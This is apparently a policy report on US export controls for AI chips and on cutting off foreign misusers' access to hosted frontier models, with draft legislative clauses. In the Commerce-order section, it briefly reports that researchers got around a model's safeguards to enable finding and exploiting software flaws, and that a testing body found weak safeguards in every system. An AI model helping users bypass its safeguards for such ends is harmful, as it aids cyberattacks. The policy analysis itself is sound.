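Whether the amendment applies depends on the recipient's country, and the recipient's conduct matters only for the weaker class of chips. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai would need a licence because it is in China. An Emirati company that did research for the Chinese army would not need one under this Act, though Commerce's own rules might still stop the sale. The Act would also not restrict chip sales to a government outside the countries of concern that used the chips to track dissidents. Its closest equivalent to a human rights condition is the word "surveillance".

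The last row of the table is closer to a working conduct rule. Large American cloud companies could move covered chips to most other countries without a licence if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, screened their customers and submitted to yearly audits or attestations. Entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of such a company. Unlike a Chinese buyer, these firms could meet every condition by their own efforts and expect a reward for doing so.

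### Cancelled licences and an open-ended freeze

The amendment would cancel every existing licence for covered chips to countries of concern on the day it became law. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, so most of Commerce's approvals for Chinese buyers would probably lapse unused anyway. The arms laws often protect deals that a buyer has already signed, and disputes over undelivered weapons followed the cut-offs against Turkey and Pakistan. The amendment would leave little room for such disputes because it cancels every existing licence.

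Commerce would then have to reject every new application within one business day. The freeze would end 14 days after the department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping ahead of China. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could keep the exports stopped by leaving it unwritten. One that wanted to allow H200 sales would have to finish it quickly. Delay has the opposite effect on arms exports, which continue when officials put off a finding about a recipient.

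Commerce also could not change the performance thresholds for either class until 24 months after it submits the strategy. It could then change them if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change did not harm national security. The ban has no waiver, but the executive could use this power to narrow it by regulation. For example, raising the restricted threshold could move Blackwell chips into the class that officials are allowed to license.

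### Permanent, two years or eighteen months

| | December 2025 bill | January 2026 committee text | April 2026 Senate bill | June 2026 House amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most powerful chips** | Same rules as other covered chips | Mandatory denial | Mandatory denial | Mandatory denial |
| **Joint resolution clause** | Yes, with a fast track | Yes | No | Yes, without a fast track |
| **Thresholds fixed for** | 18 months after the strategy | At least 24 months after it | 24 months after it | 24 months after it |

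The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the January text 42 to 2. In April, the Republican Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It kept the certifications and the ban but dropped the clause on a joint resolution.

In July senators put the Act into their version of the defence bill. A news report republished as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) said this version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. But the April and June texts give the ban no end date, so the "two years" probably refers to the 24 months in which Commerce could not change the thresholds. If so, people who call the ban permanent and people who call it temporary may be describing the same design, in which the ban stays in force but officials can eventually change its thresholds. The Senate may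 instead have added a real expiry date. Banks's own summary, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes the Act as affirming President Trump's existing prohibition and extending it "for 18 months".

Its length determines how much time the Trump administration would have to loosen the rules once the period ends. If the period ran from a signature in December 2026, 24 months would end a few weeks before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Eighteen months would end in June 2028, leaving his administration about seven months.

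The summary suggests a larger change for H200-class chips. Commerce would certify that an export will not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or let unauthorised people use the chips remotely. The summary omits the phrase "has not, does not, and will not" and any mention of the American lead in computing power. An official could sign this for Tencent, because being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself break Commerce's rules. The summary also does not mention a vote in Congress, the cancelled licences or the freeze. On this wording, the Senate version would mostly have Commerce vouch for promises that exporters already make under the January 2026 rule. Congress could still blame Commerce for signing if the promises proved false.

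### Into the defence bill

An earlier Banks bill, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries of concern, but it set no test of the foreign buyer's conduct. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Banks says the January 2026 rule adopted its main ideas, and the rule does require exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

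The Senate's defence bill stalled in July 2026, when Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* notes that the House version had no comparable chip provisions. Mast's June amendment was therefore not included. Then the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed gave both parties a reason to act.

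On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act and two related bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the bills changed very little in negotiations. She describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting "at least 18 months", which points to the Senate's version. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it.

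Rules that Congress writes into the annual defence bill are likely to bind a president more than the power to vote on each chip sale later. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the current bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war. A resolution against a single chip licence would not have that protection from a veto.

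### Finding a chip and its user

The Chip Security Act, one of the two related bills, would help officials learn whether a buyer has kept its word. Commerce would have to require that exported advanced chips carry some means of tracking their location or monitoring stocks, so that a company could not secretly pass them on to China. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a barred user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

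One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a message travels from a server in Singapore to a chip and back within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, and China is about twice as far away. A slower reply proves much less, because a congested network can also cause it, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all. A law that relied on these checks would have to specify what happens when a chip does not reply. If the supplier could keep shipping until someone proved diversion, a smuggler could avoid the cut-off by unplugging the chips.

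An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report its chips' locations for government audits. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate committee. The requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers, but it does not test whether tracking works against a customer who wants to cheat. Bill Huizenga's House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sensibly starts with an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably verify a chip's location.

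The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, covers remote users, whom tracking cannot detect. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote use of covered equipment if the department finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This is closer to a conduct test than anything in the ban on restricted chips, because officials would have to consider what the user might do.

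The June version of the OVERWATCH Act covers exports and transfers of chips but does not directly restrict renting them. Eastland reports that the version in the defence bill includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. If those provisions give Commerce express authority, they would remove much of the legal doubt over its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

### The satellite precedent

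In 1998, worried about technology reaching China, Congress used the defence bill for fiscal year 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as defence articles and move their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Khawam cites this to show that Congress can reverse an administration's decision to relax controls on a commercial product.

But the 1998 law moved satellites into the arms-export system, with its congressional review and existing cut-offs. The OVERWATCH Act would leave chips with Commerce and copy only some features of that system. If Congress reclassified AI chips as it did satellites, section 502B would cover commercial licences for any foreign army or police force, so a finding of persistent gross abuses by the Emirati government would stop chip exports to its armed forces. The OVERWATCH Act would not cover those exports.

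The State Department would take on a heavy licensing burden, because companies buy AI chips by the million, including companies in close allies. The arms cut-offs would also still depend on findings that officials rarely make. Congress could get much of the benefit with a smaller burden by adding AI chips to the crime-control equipment that section 502B already covers.

### Arguments against the Act

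David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. That claim is weak constitutionally, because presidents control exports only under laws that Congress passed, and a joint resolution goes to the president for signature. Section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act already bans arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, although the president can waive that ban.

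The better, practical version of the argument is that a president negotiating with Beijing might want to offer Blackwell chips in return for something, and the Act would forbid it. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have them, so the Act's ban would change little at first. Supporters want to stop him or a successor from changing course, and they have some reason to worry. In April 2025 his administration announced a ban on selling the H20 to China, then reversed it a few months later. By December it was ready to allow sales of the far more powerful H200. The lack of a waiver still seems a risk, given how quickly Congress had to write exemptions after the nuclear sanctions of 1998. A waiver that required Congress's approval would allow for a real emergency without letting the president trade away the Act's ban.

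The Act would also cost American companies sales. Khawam estimates that the ban would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new chips come out. The US Treasury would lose the 25% tariff it collects on covered chips bound for China. In the short run the loss looks small, because Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) replies in its April endorsement of the Act that American firms should not have to queue behind customers in countries of concern. This is a good answer while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose revenue on each blocked sale. American AI developers have a commercial interest in restricting the exports, because they compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has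 compared the exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The hardest objection to judge is that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because that preserves American leverage, whereas strict controls give the Chinese market to companies such as Huawei. Under a permanent ban, Huawei could indeed count on customers who have no alternative supplier.

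Supporters answer that Huawei cannot yet replace the chips the ban would withhold. In its January endorsement, FDD Action (2026) points to Huawei's slower memory, weaker links between chips and immature software, and quotes an Alibaba AI researcher who thought American computing power might be ten to a hundred times greater than China's. Khawam adds that the January 2026 rule could let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. If those figures are right, selling the chips would speed up Chinese AI considerably in the short term.

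China also seems determined to build its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. It told companies not to buy the H20 when Washington allowed its sale, then held up the H200. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor association, said in January that even with Nvidia's chips, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". If he is right, sales would create less lasting dependence than Sacks hoped, and the United States would have little leverage to lose. That leverage would also matter only if Washington were willing to stop the supply, and it has often been reluctant to cut off countries that buy its arms.

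The June amendment would require Commerce to determine, as part of a strategy, whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips, and what Chinese AI could achieve without American chips. Congress would receive the findings only after the ban had taken effect.

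## Could access to frontier AI models be cut off for misuse?

A foreign police force can use advanced AI without buying any chips. It can pay for online access to a model hosted on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. It can also download a model's weights and run them on its own or rented computers. A supplier can cut off access to a hosted model much faster than it can take weapons back from an army. But US law barely regulates who may use hosted models, and a customer who loses access can switch to a rival or to a downloadable model that is a few months behind the most advanced ones.

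### Weapons, chips, hosted models and weights

| | Can the supplier withdraw it after delivery? | Can the supplier see the use? | How easily can the recipient replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapon** | No, but it can stop parts, ammunition and repairs | Only through inspections and outside reports | Slowly, because crews and spare parts suit particular equipment |
| **Chip** | No, but it can stop further chips | Rarely, since location checks do not reveal the use | With difficulty, while rival chips are weaker |
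| **Hosted model** | Yes, within hours | Often, if the provider keeps records | At once from a rival, or with a downloadable model some months behind |
| **Downloadable weights** | No, but it can withhold the next version | No | It keeps its copy, so it has nothing to replace |

A provider can withdraw a hosted model simply by closing an account, whereas the 1975 arms embargo left Turkey with the American weapons it already had. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of its new Fable 5 model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

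A provider can also withdraw part of a service. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* points out that the provider of a hosted system keeps control of the system's performance, tools, updates and monitoring. The provider could stop a police force from uploading photographs but still let it translate documents.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can keep a record unless it has promised not to. It may see much less when the model runs on a customer's secure network. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic asked the Pentagon about the reported use, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which suggests the company could not find out from its own records. A foreign army with a similar arrangement would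 probably be just as hard to monitor.

Downloadable weights give the supplier the least control. Once a government has a copy, it can make more, remove the safeguards and run the model offline. A cut-off therefore has to take effect before the government downloads the weights.

### How long would the leverage last?

The threat of losing access to a hosted model is weaker when the best alternative is nearly as good. If one company refuses to supply a government, that government may be able to switch to a rival's model of similar quality. If every American company has to refuse, the government can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese.

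Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, cites a gap of three to seven months on the same index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

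The lag seems to be longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's average would give a lag of nearly eight months. Interconnects adds that such comparisons use simple standard setups rather than the coding tools that companies train their models to use, so none of these figures is precise.

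Suppose a government loses its hosted model on 1 January. It can download an equally good open model around 1 May on the four-month estimate, or around the end of August on the longest estimate. American companies will have released better models by then, so the government remains several months behind while the ban lasts. This delay could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's model misses, but it matters much less for work that last year's models already did well. The government would also need enough chips to run a large open model, so export controls on chips make a model cut-off more effective.

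These estimates leave little time for an investigation. British officials took almost eleven months to suspend arms licences for Israel. If officials took that long to cut off access to a misused model, the recipient could probably download an equally capable one before the ban began.

### Which US law reaches model access?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. Commerce never enforced it, and the November 2026 chip rule deleted the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce's general rules on listed companies and military users may still apply to a transfer of weights, but no export control is specific to model weights.

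Even if the control on model weights had been in force, it would have done little about a police force that misused AI, because it did not cover open-weight models or the use of hosted models.

The US government has restricted foreign access to hosted models once, in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group that defends computer networks and infrastructure. Officials then heard that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Bypassing them could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff.

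The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly. The department did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models.

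On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The episode lasted 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

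The order cut off foreign users regardless of their conduct, so it applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence agency. It depended on users' nationality and the strength of the model's safeguards, and it ended because of promises the developer made.

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein finds its authority plausible, though he calls the facts murky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a rule against exports that may reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians.

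The harder legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated merely using cloud software remotely as outside its rules. This is one reason Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order. The repeal of the controls on 30 June may have left the court with little to decide, in which case the question would still be unresolved if another letter were issued.

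The November 2026 chip rule applies indirectly to some hosted models. If a customer of a foreign data centre uses the centre's chips to supply AI models to Chinese companies, that computing power can count towards the limit above which the chips need a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The older human rights laws mostly do not apply. Section 502B can forbid a licence, but a foreign police force normally does not need one to use a hosted model. The Leahy laws would apply if American aid paid for a unit's subscription, but not, at least as the executive branch interprets them, if the unit's own government paid.

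### When companies set the conditions

Companies have applied conduct conditions to AI services more directly than the government has. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said that the review had supported parts of the report and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

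Microsoft took about seven weeks to act, whereas the State Department had a backlog of more than twelve years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft only had to find a breach of its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and not a gross violation of human rights. But Microsoft also acted without reading the customer's files, using only its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used.

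The penalty was narrow, since Microsoft kept supplying Israel with other services, including cybersecurity. It may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's servers instead.

Anthropic's rule on Chinese-controlled customers, also from September 2025, is based on ownership. It bars any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, such as China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore ineligible regardless of how it behaves.

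In 2026 the US government moved against Anthropic after the company tried to limit how the defence department used Claude. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. It wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable. The department demanded "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

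Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 27 August a California judge struck down the first, which required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and found that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority held that a company "manipulates" its product by training a model to refuse certain tasks. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depended on what the company did (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

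Training a model to refuse is an attractive way to enforce a condition because it works before harm occurs and needs no official finding. The appeals ruling makes this approach riskier for a company that also wants American defence contracts, although the ruling does not stop anyone from restricting foreign customers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the department could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Refusals are also imperfect. Harris and Cho note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

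| Decision | Who found the facts | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and the Israeli unit** | Journalists, then Microsoft's review | The ministry, if its contract allowed it |
| **Anthropic's ownership rule** | Anthropic | The customer, if its contract allowed it |
| **Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic** | Defence secretary | Anthropic, in two federal courts |
| **Commerce's order of June 2026** | Commerce secretary, without published reasons | Anthropic or an affected customer, in court |

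The suppliers had better routes of appeal than their customers. The Palestinians whose calls the Israeli unit recorded had no formal part in Microsoft's decision and could not have appealed if the company had kept supplying the unit.

### One police unit, three clauses

In an invented case, the government of a country friendly to the United States pays an American company for a hosted model. The passport office uses it to check applications, and hospitals use it to summarise patient records. On 1 March a police intelligence unit uploads 5,000 photographs of a peaceful rally. The model matches clothing, tattoos and banners with public social media posts, and the police arrest 140 people and hold them without charge. A newspaper reports this on 1 April.

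A country-wide cut-off modelled on section 502B might read:

> If the President determines that a government engages in a consistent pattern of gross violations of human rights, no American company may provide that government with access to a hosted frontier model.

One rally is unlikely to count as a consistent pattern. If it did, the hospitals would lose their model along with the police, which gives the president a good reason not to make the determination. The clause sets no deadline, so the unit could keep working through its photographs while officials decided whether to make one.

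A unit-level bar modelled on the Leahy laws would avoid most of that:

> No American company may provide a foreign police or military unit with access to a hosted model if the Secretary of State has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights.

The newspaper report might be credible enough, and the hospitals would keep their access. But the detention triggers the cut-off, and it must be prolonged to count as a gross violation, so a police force that held protesters for two days and then released them might escape the bar. The best evidence is in the company's records, which the clause does not require it to share. A barred unit could also use the passport office's login. The company knows which account sent a request but may not know which person sent it, much as the United States often cannot tell which battalion fired a shell from a national stockpile.

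The third clause requires certification in advance:

> No American company may provide a foreign police, military or intelligence service with access to a hosted model until the Secretary of State certifies that the service does not use AI to identify peaceful protesters.

Requiring certification before access could stop a force with a bad record before its first AI-assisted arrest. The invented unit had no such record, so the Secretary would probably have certified it based on a promise. If the certification never expired, it would still be valid after the rally. If it lasted a year and the Secretary had signed it on 1 January, the unit could keep its access for another ten months. Thousands of harmless police forces would also have to wait for certification, and some would buy from another country instead.

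### A clause that combines them

A better draft would start from the unit-level bar, name the misuse itself as the trigger, and require the provider to supply evidence:

> (1) A foreign police, military or intelligence unit may use an American hosted model only through an account in its own name.
> (2) The provider must keep that account's records for 90 days, and must tell the Secretary of State if it finds credible evidence that the unit used the model to identify peaceful protesters for arrest.
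> (3) Within 30 days of receiving credible information of this kind from any source, the Secretary must decide whether to bar the unit. If the Secretary misses that deadline, every American provider must suspend the unit's access until the Secretary decides.
> (4) The President may waive a bar or suspension once, for 60 days, after giving Congress the reasons in writing.
> (5) The unit regains access when the Secretary certifies that the government has released the protesters and is prosecuting the officials responsible, and an independent auditor confirms that the unit has stopped using the model this way.
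> (6) The unit or its provider may ask an independent panel to review the evidence, but access stays suspended during the review.

In the invented case, the records of 1 March survive until 30 May, so they are still available when the newspaper reports the arrests. If the Secretary receives the report that day, the unit loses access by 1 May. The trigger no longer depends on how long the police hold anyone. Because paragraph 3 binds every American provider, the unit cannot move to another American provider, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned.

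The waiver has to be short because the threat of losing access gives leverage only until an equally good model is free to download. If the president used the waiver on 1 May, the unit would keep its access until 30 June. On the four-month estimate, a model as good as the one it had on 1 April would be free to download by about 1 August. A 60-day waiver would use up about two-thirds of the time left on 1 May, and a yearly waiver like the one in the child soldiers law would use up all of it.

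The conditions for restoring access are the most demanding part of this draft. A government that no longer needed the American model would have little reason to prosecute its own police to regain access. Congress could instead restore limited functions, such as translation, once the government released the protesters, and keep image analysis blocked until the prosecutions began. Hosted models make this staged restoration possible.

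The draft still has gaps. A barred unit could borrow an account from an office the clause doesn't cover, although a provider might notice if, for example, a passport office uploaded photographs of a rally. The unit could also hire a private contractor to use the model for it. Another line could suspend any customer that uses the model on a barred unit's behalf.

### Privacy, sovereignty and rival suppliers

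A provider cannot enforce this clause well without looking at what its customers ask. Microsoft could see from its business records that a customer was using an unusual amount of storage, but not whether the customer was searching for protesters or for missing children. A person or an automated system would have to examine the photographs and the request.

Those records would contain the protesters' faces and names. A hacker could steal them, and an American agency could demand them for its own purposes. The draft reduces the risk by covering only security units and letting the provider delete most records after 90 days. It could also require software to screen requests first, so staff read only the requests it flags. I think that is acceptable for a police intelligence unit, but a clause that covered every hospital and private citizen would create a bigger surveillance problem than the one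 it solved.

Foreign governments also object that if their ministries depend on a hosted model, a company or an official in another country can switch it off. The order of June 2026 cut off allies and adversaries alike, with almost no notice and no misconduct on their part. There is a good argument for a narrow clause with published terms and a review panel, since no government has a right to another country's technology and no police force has a legitimate claim to help with arresting peaceful protesters. That argument is much weaker as a defence of an unpublished letter. A customer that might lose access however it behaves has less reason to keep the rules and more reason to download a model.

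The police unit in the example would probably switch to an open-weight model anyway. Matching photographs with social media posts may not need the newest model, and third-party companies host open-weight models for customers and promise to keep no records. The police could then continue the arrests, and the American company would no longer see any of them. Supporters of a cut-off can answer that the company at least stops taking part, which was also the main achievement of the Dutch ban on F-35 parts.

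The risk of losing customers is a reason to keep the clause narrow. Most governments that use American models will never use them to identify protesters, and a bar on a single unit gives other customers little reason to leave. A country-wide ban would also push hospitals and tax offices towards rival suppliers, and their accounts are part of what a government would lose by protecting its police.
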